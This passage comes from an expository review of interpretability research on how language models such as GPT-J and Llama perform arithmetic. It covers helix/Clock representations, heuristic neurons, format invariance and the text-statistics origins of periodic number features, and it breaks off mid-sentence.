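Adding 37 and 45 this way needs no separate step for the carry from 7 + 5. On the circle of period 10, the total angle passes 360° and wraps around. The tens digit comes from the circle of period 100, where each angle represents the full number, 37 or 45.

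A model can't add the angles directly, because the residual stream holds only their sines and cosines. It has to multiply these and combine the products. On the circle of period 10, the number 37 has a cosine of −0.309 and a sine of −0.951, and 45 has a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The two identities for adding angles give

$$\cos = (-0.309)(-1) - (-0.951)(0) = 0.309$$

$$\sin = (-0.951)(-1) + (-0.309)(0) = 0.951$$

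which are the coordinates of 72°.

The model then has to turn the four positions into one answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular arithmetic in small transformers, writes the read-out for addition as a weighted sum of cosines. With the periods of the helix, the score of a candidate $c$ is

$$S(c) = \sum_{T} A_T \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(82-c)}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

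where $A_T$ is the weight of each circle. At $c = 82$ every cosine equals 1. With all the weights set to 1, the correct answer scores 4, and 81 scores only about 1.1. Almost all of the gap comes from the shorter periods, since the circle of period 100 gives 81 a score of 0.998.

The method is weak at separating some numbers. By the same formula, 72 and 92 both score 3.81, close to 82's score of 4, because they match 82 on every circle except the largest. The number 182 also scores 4 because it has the same position as 82 on all four circles, so only the linear term distinguishes the two. This matters in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment because almost half the sums have answers of 100 or more. They also found neurons in GPT-J whose effects on the answer repeat every 200 numbers, and suggest that these neurons separate answers below 100 from those above.

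Since the helix contains a line, a model could in principle add numbers using only the line, without the circles. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, added the points for two numbers, and took the number whose point was closest to the result. The line fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But for answers below 100, adding along the line was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

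The low accuracy is less surprising if the $R^2$ describes how well a position on the line predicts the number. The typical error would then be about 1.6, which is enough to miss the exact answer most of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles work like an error-correcting code, in which several imprecise measurements combine into a precise one.

### The steps inside GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide addition in GPT-J into four steps:

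1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions in the prompt.
2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position, the "=" sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to produce the helix for $a + b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The main evidence for the third step is that the answer's helix appears at the last position. At some layers, fitting that position's vectors with the helix for $a+b$ and patching in the fit restored more of the correct answer's logit with 9 parameters than a PCA baseline did with 27.

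They then looked for the parts of the network responsible. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each layer, and each head has its own pattern of which positions it takes information from. Patching 20 of them restored 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 attend to the two numbers and pass on their helices. Five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last position and add the answer's helix directly to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both.

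To check this sorting, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the heads' outputs with the helices that each type should produce, and blocked the effects that type shouldn't have. The 20 heads kept almost 80% of their combined effect. When no mixed heads were allowed, 70% remained. The four mixed heads are the only ones that might help build the answer's helix, so the MLPs must do most of the building.

An MLP can change the logits directly or indirectly, through later layers. Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the total effect, and they fall into two groups. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for $a+b$ fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and the MLPs' effect is mostly indirect. From layer 19 on, the helix fits the outputs less well and more of the effect is direct. We would expect this pattern if the first group builds the answer and the second turns it into logits.

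However, the pattern also fits other methods of addition. Any calculation that produced 82 and stored it in GPT-J's usual format for numbers would leave a helix for 82 at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat creating that helix as the crux of the Clock algorithm, and take its presence as compelling evidence that all three models use it. But the helix is better evidence of how the models represent the answer than of how they compute it.

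### What the neurons respond to

GPT-J's MLPs have too many neurons to patch one at a time, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. They kept the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the total, and fixed every other neuron at its average value. The model still completed 80% of the prompts.

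They then took each neuron's preactivation, its value before the MLP applies its nonlinear function, and plotted it for all pairs of $a$ and $b$. The plots show regular stripes. Measured against $a+b$, the most common periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same ones as in the helix. For each neuron $n$, they fitted the formula

$$N_n(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\, t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right), \qquad t \in \{a,\ b,\ a+b\}$$

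where the values of $c$ say how strongly the neuron responds to each term and the values of $d$ shift the waves. Each neuron has 27 adjustable values, which have to describe its response to 10,000 different sums.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real preactivations of those neurons with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance it has with the real ones. In the fits, neurons before layer 19 respond mostly to $a$ and $b$ separately, and later ones mostly to $a+b$. This split in the preactivations agrees with the earlier result from the MLP outputs.

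This is the strongest evidence that the helix takes part in the calculation, because the neurons respond to the same periods as the helix. But the evidence is also consistent with mechanisms other than rotation. A neuron that fires whenever $a+b$ ends in 2 also has stripes of period 10, so it would fit the formula reasonably well. Researchers who think that models add with rules of thumb interpret such neurons differently.

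### Errors of ten

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums wrong, and these errors are another way to test the account. More than half of the wrong answers are numbers. Of those, 45.7% are exactly 10 too small and 27.9% are exactly 10 too large.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reject the explanation that GPT-J misses carries, which would turn 37 + 45 into 72. If it did, its answers should be 10 too small mainly when the last digits of the two numbers add up to 10 or more, and they found no significant tendency of this kind. Their test can't rule out a small effect, but missed carries also wouldn't explain why more than a quarter of the wrong answers are too large.

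They attribute the problem to the last step, where the model reads the answer from the helix. GPT-J's logits rise and fall across the possible answers, most often with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct one also get high scores. The score formula for 37 + 45 has the same weakness, since 72 and 92 score just below 82. The logits also tend to fall as the candidates get larger, which favours smaller answers. This would explain why answers are more often 10 too small than 10 too large, and may also explain why GPT-J does worse on sums of larger numbers.

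### Pythia and Llama

The three models don't support the view equally. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the main patching experiments on Pythia and Llama, but traced the individual heads, MLPs and neurons only in GPT-J:

| | GPT-J | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums correct | 80.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |
| Type of MLP | Simple | Simple | Gated |
| Helix for $a$ affects the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
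| Helix for $a+b$ at the last position | Strong | Strong | Considerably weaker |
| Role of individual parts | Traced | Not traced | Not traced |

All three models use a helix for the numbers in the prompt. The helix for the answer is weakest in Llama, which is also by far the best at addition. These experiments therefore don't show that Llama's accuracy comes from a better version of GPT-J's method.

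Kantamneni and Tegmark tentatively attribute the difference to Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed separately from the residual stream. In a blog post about the work, they add that models probably combine several algorithms, and that gated MLPs may bias models towards algorithms that GPT-J and Pythia don't use. They didn't test this, and Llama also differs from the other two in its training data and vocabulary.

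Later work on the same Llama model further supports the view. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. They had expected that it might instead rotate around a circle of twelve months.

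To find where the model adds, Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find small sets of directions in the residual stream that carry the inputs or the answer. At the last position, both inputs are present just before the MLP in layer 18, and the sum appears just after it. When they copied the sum's directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied them from a question about August into an ordinary sum, it answered 14.

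In that MLP, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, whose outputs point mainly along the directions that carry the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle of the same period.

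An experiment on two of the neurons, both with period 2, shows what the shortest circle contributes. One responds when the sum is odd and the other when both numbers are even. Without them, the model moves probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This fits the idea that small circles sharpen the answer. However, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, describes the reason for having several circles as something of an open question.

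Another result matches the tie between 82 and 182. When Feucht and colleagues copied a sum of 14 from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the probability of 114 also rose, and sometimes exceeded that of 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because those questions never require it.

The months are especially useful for comparing tokenizers. The words "six" and "August" contain no digits, and neither does the answer, so the way the tokenizer splits numbers can't directly explain why the model still uses periods of 2, 5 and 10. The tokenizer could still have shaped the mechanism during training, when Llama read and wrote many numbers as single tokens.

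These results make a circle-based mechanism much more plausible for Llama than the weak fit suggested. The fit may have been weak because Kantamneni and Tegmark used four periods and left out 20 and 50, though nobody has reported testing this. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answer by moving the sum to a new position on them. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

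### The missing multiplication

The identities for adding angles require the model to multiply a value from $a$ by a value from $b$. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) states that MLP weights can encode this multiplication directly in the small network trained on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark think GPT-J probably uses such identities, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate it in their much smaller network either.

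In GPT-J, the multiplication would be hard to spot. A neuron in a simple MLP has no direct way to multiply two of its inputs. Several neurons together can approximate a product, for example through

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

if the nonlinear function is curved enough to stand in for a square. The product would then exist only in the combined output of many neurons, and no single neuron would contain it.

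GPT-J may instead use another method, such as the Pizza method described by Zhong and colleagues. In that method, the averaged point is at half the angle of the sum, so the network then has to double the angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark point to later work in which the MLP does the doubling by approximating an integral. The Clock and Pizza methods end with the same position on the circle, so finding the answer's helix can't distinguish between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model uses together.

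Llama's gated MLPs should make the multiplication easier to find. Each neuron computes

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot h) \times (u \cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the vector from the residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and makes large negative ones almost zero. If $g$ reads one number and $u$ reads the other, the neuron multiplies them.

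Feucht and colleagues found this division of labour in about 17 of the 28 neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. In one neuron with period 5, $g$ responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and $u$ responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up, and the total points to the right place on the circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the total points to 22 on each of the four circles they plotted.

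For ordinary sums such as 37 + 45, however, $g$ and $u$ each respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues think the layers before layer 18, which they didn't analyse in the same detail, may already partly combine the two numbers.

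## The view that models add with a bag of heuristics

A neuron that responds to both numbers in a sum may implement a simple rule rather than part of a rotation. For example, the rule might be "if the answer is between 150 and 180, raise the scores of the numbers in that range". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models do arithmetic by combining many such rules, each implemented by a single neuron.

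Nikankin and colleagues think models memorise a collection of rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are largely unrelated and work in no particular order. They place this view between two others. In one, a model runs a single general algorithm, such as the Clock algorithm or the column-by-column addition a child uses. In the other, it memorises the answers to problems in its training data.

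A few loose rules can be enough to identify an answer. The paper's running example is "226 − 68 =", with the answer 158. A rule for results between 150 and 180 fits 31 numbers, and 16 of them also fit a second rule, for even results. Of these 16, only 158, 168 and 178 fit a third rule, for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 also fits a fourth, for results with a 5 in the tens place. In a model, each rule slightly raises the logits of the numbers that fit it rather than eliminating the others, and 158 ends up with the highest logit because it fits the most rules. The model can therefore still get the answer right if one rule fails.

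### Finding the parts that do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues did most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning it or giving it worked examples. Each prompt has two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign. Division ignores the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. To find the relevant parts of the model, they used 100 prompts per operation that the model answers correctly.

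They started with activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If that part matters, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. With $r$ as the original answer and $r'$ as the other one, they measured the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} + \frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}\right) - 1$$

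where $P$ is the probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it.

Few attention heads had a large effect. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads appear in the circuits for all four operations. At the "=" sign, one of them brings in information from the first number, one from the operation and one from the second number. Blocking the flow of information from earlier tokens into the positions of the two numbers and the operation made no difference, so each head passes on information about a single token. The heads can't work in the same way if the tokenizer splits 226 into digits.

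The MLPs mattered more than the attention heads. The first MLP acts at the two numbers and the operation, where it seems to add information about each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers near 17 or 170. The middle and late MLPs act at the "=" sign.

Together, these parts form what researchers call a circuit, a small part of the network that does most of the work on a task. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation over all the arithmetic prompts. They then compared the logit of the correct answer with the highest logit of any token. Writing this ratio as $NL$, the circuit's faithfulness is

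$$F = \frac{NL_{\text{circuit}} - NL_{\text{nothing}}}{NL_{\text{full model}} - NL_{\text{nothing}}}$$

where "nothing" means that every part has its average activation. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. The average across the four operations was 0.96, and multiplication had the lowest score, 0.90. Faithfulness isn't the same as accuracy, though. If the logit of 158 is just below that of 168, the circuit still gets a score near 1, but its answer is wrong.

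To find where the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues then trained a linear probe at every layer and position to choose the correct answer from 1,000 possible ones. The probes were accurate only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 onward in the 32-layer model. Since nearly all the important parts in those layers are MLPs, the MLPs probably produce the answer.

### From layers to single neurons

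An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, which depends on the prompt, and $v_n$ is a vector fixed by training. The more strongly the neuron fires, the more of $v_n$ it adds to the residual stream. The activation therefore determines when a rule applies, and the vector determines which answers it favours.

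Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect. Keeping only the top 200 in each layer from layer 16 on, about 1.5% of the neurons there, was enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of each operation's important neurons were unique to it, so the researchers treated each operation as a separate circuit of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers.

For each of these neurons, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. They also converted its vector $v_n$ into logits, to see which numbers it promotes. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active on subtraction prompts with results between 150 and 180, including 226 − 68, and it promotes the numbers in that range. From plots like this, they defined five types of heuristic:

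| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result is in some interval | Results from 150 to 180, in subtraction |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | Results divisible by 8, in subtraction |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Results with a 6 in the tens place, in addition |
| Equal operands | Both numbers are the same | Promotes 0, in subtraction |
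| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values | Results of 1, 2, 7 or 8, in division |

Some of the rules have little to do with decimal digits. When the model multiplies, one neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13. The ten numbers it promotes most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is a direct heuristic, meaning that its activation depends on both numbers and it promotes matching answers. Indirect heuristics depend on only one of the numbers, so they can't determine the answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 activates during addition when the first number is between 0 and 50. The numbers it promotes most include 922, 873 and 753, which are too large to be the sum of two numbers up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues think that indirect heuristics often supply features that later layers use.

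### Matching neurons to rules

With thousands of neurons and many possible rules, they automated the labelling. To decide whether a neuron follows a rule, the program works as follows:

1. It records the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. For a direct heuristic, it multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's vector gives the correct answer. A neuron then gets credit only for promoting correct answers.
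3. It lists the prompts that fit the rule and counts them. Call the count $k$.
4. It takes the $k$ prompts with the highest values for the neuron.
5. It calculates what share of those prompts also fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

Numbers from 0 to 300 give 45,451 subtraction prompts with a non-negative result, and 4,216 of these have a result from 150 to 180. To count as a heuristic for this range, a neuron must have at least 2,530 (60%) of those 4,216 prompts among its top 4,216. A neuron unrelated to the rule would have about 9% by chance, so 60% is a demanding standard here.

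The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, and many got several. Nikankin and colleagues found no clear pattern in the other 9%. They set the threshold by hand, checking examples to balance false matches against missed ones.

The same threshold is much easier to pass for broad rules. Half of all results are even, so an unrelated neuron has about 50% overlap with the rule "the result is even". A neuron that fires only for results ending in 4 would have about 56% overlap, even if its other activations were random. With a slight preference for other even numbers, it would also be labelled as a neuron for even results. The 91% is good evidence that most of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence that each neuron's label is correct.

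In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later applied a stricter test to the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found fewer kinds of remainder rules. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then measured how well this contribution separates sums with a given property from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation.

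For each possible last digit of the answer, at least one neuron scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the tens digit, but these were noisier and may respond to the approximate size of the sum instead. They credit Nikankin and colleagues with finding the same features first.

They then looked for remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9. Only 2 and 5 produced clear results, with one neuron each. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factors with 10, every neuron stayed close to chance. This suggests that the remainder rules for addition are mostly about the last digit. The examples with 8 and 13 don't contradict this, because they come from subtraction and multiplication.

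### Removing the heuristics

If the heuristics work as described, switching off the neurons for one heuristic should mainly affect the prompts that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested each heuristic by setting the activations of its neurons to zero on 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that don't. For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the prompts that fit. Accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

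They give two reasons why the drop isn't larger. Some neurons don't fire for every prompt that fits their rule, so the model doesn't always depend on them. Several types of heuristic also support each answer, so the others remain when one is removed.

In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed several heuristics at once. For each prompt, they worked out which heuristics should apply to its numbers and its answer, then switched off the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that didn't apply. Both groups came from the 3,200 important neurons, so the comparison is fair.

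This result supports the labels, since they predict which neurons the model needs for a given prompt, but it doesn't show that the neurons act independently. Neurons in one coordinated calculation could also each respond to certain answers, and removing the ones that respond to 158 would also make the model worse at producing that answer.

### Why the model gets some answers wrong

Llama 3 8B gets 84% of the multiplication prompts right and between 92% and 97% of the others. Nikankin and colleagues see these errors as a sign that it doesn't run a true algorithm, which would work for every pair of numbers. They considered two explanations. The model might have too few rules that apply to some prompts, or it might have enough rules, but they don't promote the answer strongly enough.

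Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because these neurons promote the correct answer too weakly. The evidence for this is thin, as the difference is small and the sample has only 100 prompts. The conclusion also doesn't explain why the neurons promote the correct answer less on those prompts.

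### How the heuristics develop in training

Nikankin and colleagues checked when the heuristics appear during training by using copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved and published along the way. They looked at versions 10,000 training steps apart, from step 23,000, the first at which the model was reasonably good at arithmetic, to the final version at step 143,000.

The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually, and some were already present at the earliest checkpoint. Each earlier checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that later disappeared, but those it shared with the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution.

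They also repeated the second removal experiment on every version, using 50 correct prompts per operation. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every version. If the model had first relied on another method, the early versions should have kept some accuracy.

This differs from the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which memorised its training examples before it learned a general method. But the analysis of Pythia starts at step 23,000, when the model can already do some arithmetic, so it can't rule out a short period of memorisation before then.

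### Results for other models

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In all three, a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers write the answer. A small share of the neurons is again enough to do this, and switching off the neurons that match a prompt lowers accuracy more than switching off random ones. Llama 3 70B is the most similar to Llama 3 8B, and switching off the matching neurons has a larger effect in these two models than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

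The models differ greatly in how well they do arithmetic:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores make Pythia and GPT-J look better at division than they are, because the answer to half the prompts is 0. GPT-J did far better at addition in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, which only used numbers up to 99.

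The experiments use only prompts that the model answers correctly, which for Pythia and GPT-J are a minority of the sums. These two models' wrong answers might come from the same heuristics or from something else, so the evidence for a bag of heuristics is strongest for the two Llama models, which share a tokenizer.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

All these experiments use prompts written in symbols, such as "226 − 68 =". If the neurons hold general rules of arithmetic, the model should also use them when the same calculation appears in a word problem or a program. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote each problem in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem, with the answer always a single token at the end.

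The models' accuracy varies greatly with the format of the problem. Llama 3 8B got 75.4% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. Llama 3.2 1B got 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%. The models might use different neurons for each format, or use the same neurons less reliably in some formats.

Naganna and colleagues trained probes the same way Nikankin and colleagues had. In Llama 3 8B, probe accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats. The other two models also reached this point at the same layer in every format. Naganna and colleagues then ranked the neurons in Llama 3 8B from layer 16 onward, separately for each format. They used a quick gradient-based estimate to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched those one by one to get the final order.

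The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and less further down the rankings, so the most important neurons are the most likely to be shared across formats.

To test what the shared neurons do, Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other late-layer neurons with their averages. For addition and subtraction, the logit of the correct answer recovered almost fully when they took the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer in each format. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Replacing only the shared neurons' activations quickly damaged performance, while replacing those of the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact, so these results apply only to the last part of the calculation.

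They also looked at problems that the model solves in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, using up to 600 problems for each pair of formats. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% of the errors when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent with activations from code. Copying random neurons corrected almost none of the errors.

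Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses a different circuit. The 97% result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the copied activations come from the layers where the model writes its answer and may just carry the finished answer into the failed run. If so, the experiment shows that the same neurons write the answer in every format, but it doesn't show what went wrong earlier.

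They also applied the 0.6 matching procedure to the shared neurons in each format. In Llama 3 8B, 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons got a label, or 76%. To measure agreement, they checked whether a neuron got the same set of labels in all three formats, and how much the sets overlapped between pairs of formats (the labels in common as a share of all the labels in either set):

| Operation | Same labels in all three formats | Average overlap between two formats |
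|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |
| Average | 30.6% | 0.75 |

Randomly shuffling the labels never produced exact agreement above 9%, so the real agreement isn't due to chance. Even so, most neurons gain or lose at least one label when the format changes. Either the rules are less fixed than the word "heuristic" implies, or many neurons are close to the threshold.

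For addition in symbols, the most common labels were digit patterns in the result (808), remainders of the result (596) and ranges of the result (387). The 596 remainder labels are hard to reconcile with the study by Arora and colleagues, who found only two clear remainder neurons besides those for the last digit. The lenient threshold for broad rules probably explains part of the difference, but Arora and colleagues also used an instruction-tuned model, smaller numbers and a different measure.

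### Every model reads each number as one token

All the models in these studies of heuristic neurons read the numbers in the prompts as single tokens. Naganna and colleagues chose the Llama models for this reason. Nikankin and colleagues give 520 as the highest single-token number for GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark give different limits, but numbers up to 300 are single tokens according to both papers.

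Nikankin and colleagues say that a similar analysis might lead to different conclusions for models that read one digit at a time. They reason that the general methods people use, such as column addition, depend on splitting a number into its digits, so a tokenizer that already does this might make such a method easier for a model to learn. They didn't test a model of this kind.

A model can also separate the digits itself. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the digits in one place, using three-digit sums without carries. They found largely separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds. When they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, replacing one group's activations changed only the intended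 digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

Some neurons in these groups look like heuristics. One in the units group responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that such heuristics may be fragments of a process that handles each digit separately, which would make them more organized than the word "bag" implies. They call this preliminary because they inspected only the 20 highest-ranked neurons per group in each of ten layers. The groups also cover about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. But Llama 3 8B's tokenizer encodes 347 as one token, so it can't be what separates the digits.

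## The view that periodic features come from the statistics of text

Llama 3 has to learn about the digits of 347 in training, and according to the text-statistics view, it does so from how people write numbers, not from learning to add. The best evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who also show that the view needs more than simple counts, because how often each number appears in text is enough to produce Fourier peaks but not to make remainders readable from the embeddings.

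### Why written numbers have periods of 2, 5 and 10

Fu and colleagues found the peaks in every pretrained system they examined. These included four language models that aren't standard transformers (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear) and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, which learn one fixed vector per word from the words around it and don't do arithmetic. If the peaks were a by-product of addition in transformers, models that work differently or can't add shouldn't have them.

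The raw counts of number tokens in a training corpus have the same peaks, which may be because round numbers are more common on the web. *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, by Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, used Google in December 2004 to estimate how many pages contained each number up to 100,000. Numbers ending in 0 were on far more pages than their neighbours, and multiples of 5 were also unusually common. Some other numbers were common but didn't occur at regular intervals. For example, 2004 was on about 3 billion pages because it was the current year, and 777 was on 1.65 times as many pages as the average number near it.

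A preference for round numbers is enough to produce all the periods. Suppose that numbers ending in 0 are three times as common as most numbers, that numbers ending in 5 are twice as common, and that all the others are equally common. The pattern repeats every ten numbers. Compared with the other digits, 0 has an excess of 2 and 5 has an excess of 1. Since 5 is halfway from one 0 to the next, the wave with frequency $k/10$ has a relative strength of $|2 + (-1)^k|$:

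| Period | 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

There is a peak at 2 because multiples of 10 are even and outnumber the numbers ending in 5. Nobody in this example prefers even numbers as such.

### What a Fourier peak leaves out

In this example, 341 and 342 are equally common, so we can't tell from their counts which one is even, but the counts still have a peak at period 2. Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways models can be alike. In spectral convergence, different models have Fourier peaks at the same periods. In geometric convergence, they arrange the numbers so that a linear probe can read their remainders.

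To see how the two can come apart, sort the numbers into groups by their remainder after division by $T$. The between-class scatter, $S_B$, measures how far the average embeddings of the groups are from the overall average. The within-class scatter, $S_W$, measures how far individual numbers are from the average of their own group. Fu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

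where $\text{Tr}(S_B)$ is the between-class scatter added up over all dimensions, $N$ is the number of embeddings, and $\Phi_T$ is the total Fourier power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$. The power depends only on how far apart the group averages are. A probe also needs the groups not to overlap, which depends on the within-class scatter.

Their theorem states that without any power at these frequencies, no linear probe can do better than chance. It also states that power is not sufficient: however large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings with that much power on which every linear probe stays close to chance. To prove this, they construct an embedding with a single dimension:

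$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

The second term counts how many full groups of $T$ fit below $n$. For $T = 5$, the number 7 has a remainder of 2 and one full group below it, so $e(7) = 2A + B$. Here are the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 24 with $A = 1$ and two values of $B$:

| Remainder | Numbers | Embeddings, $B = 0.1$ | Embeddings, $B = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 |
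| 1 | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 |
| 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 2, 12, 22, 32, 42 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 | 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 3, 13, 23, 33, 43 |
| 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 | 4, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 | 4, 14, 24, 34, 44 |

With $B = 0.1$, each group has its own stretch of the line, and a linear probe can separate all five with four cuts. With $B = 10$, the remainders repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along the line. The probe can still make only four cuts, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right, compared with 5 by guessing.

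The Fourier power at these frequencies is the same in both cases, because changing $B$ moves all the group averages by the same amount. The between-class scatter stays at 2, while the within-class scatter rises from 0.02 to 200. With 1,000 numbers and $T = 10$, the best possible accuracy for a large $B$ is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can succeed if the groups are well separated in just some of them. Fu and colleagues measure this with $\lambda_{\max}$, the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter in any direction. They show that

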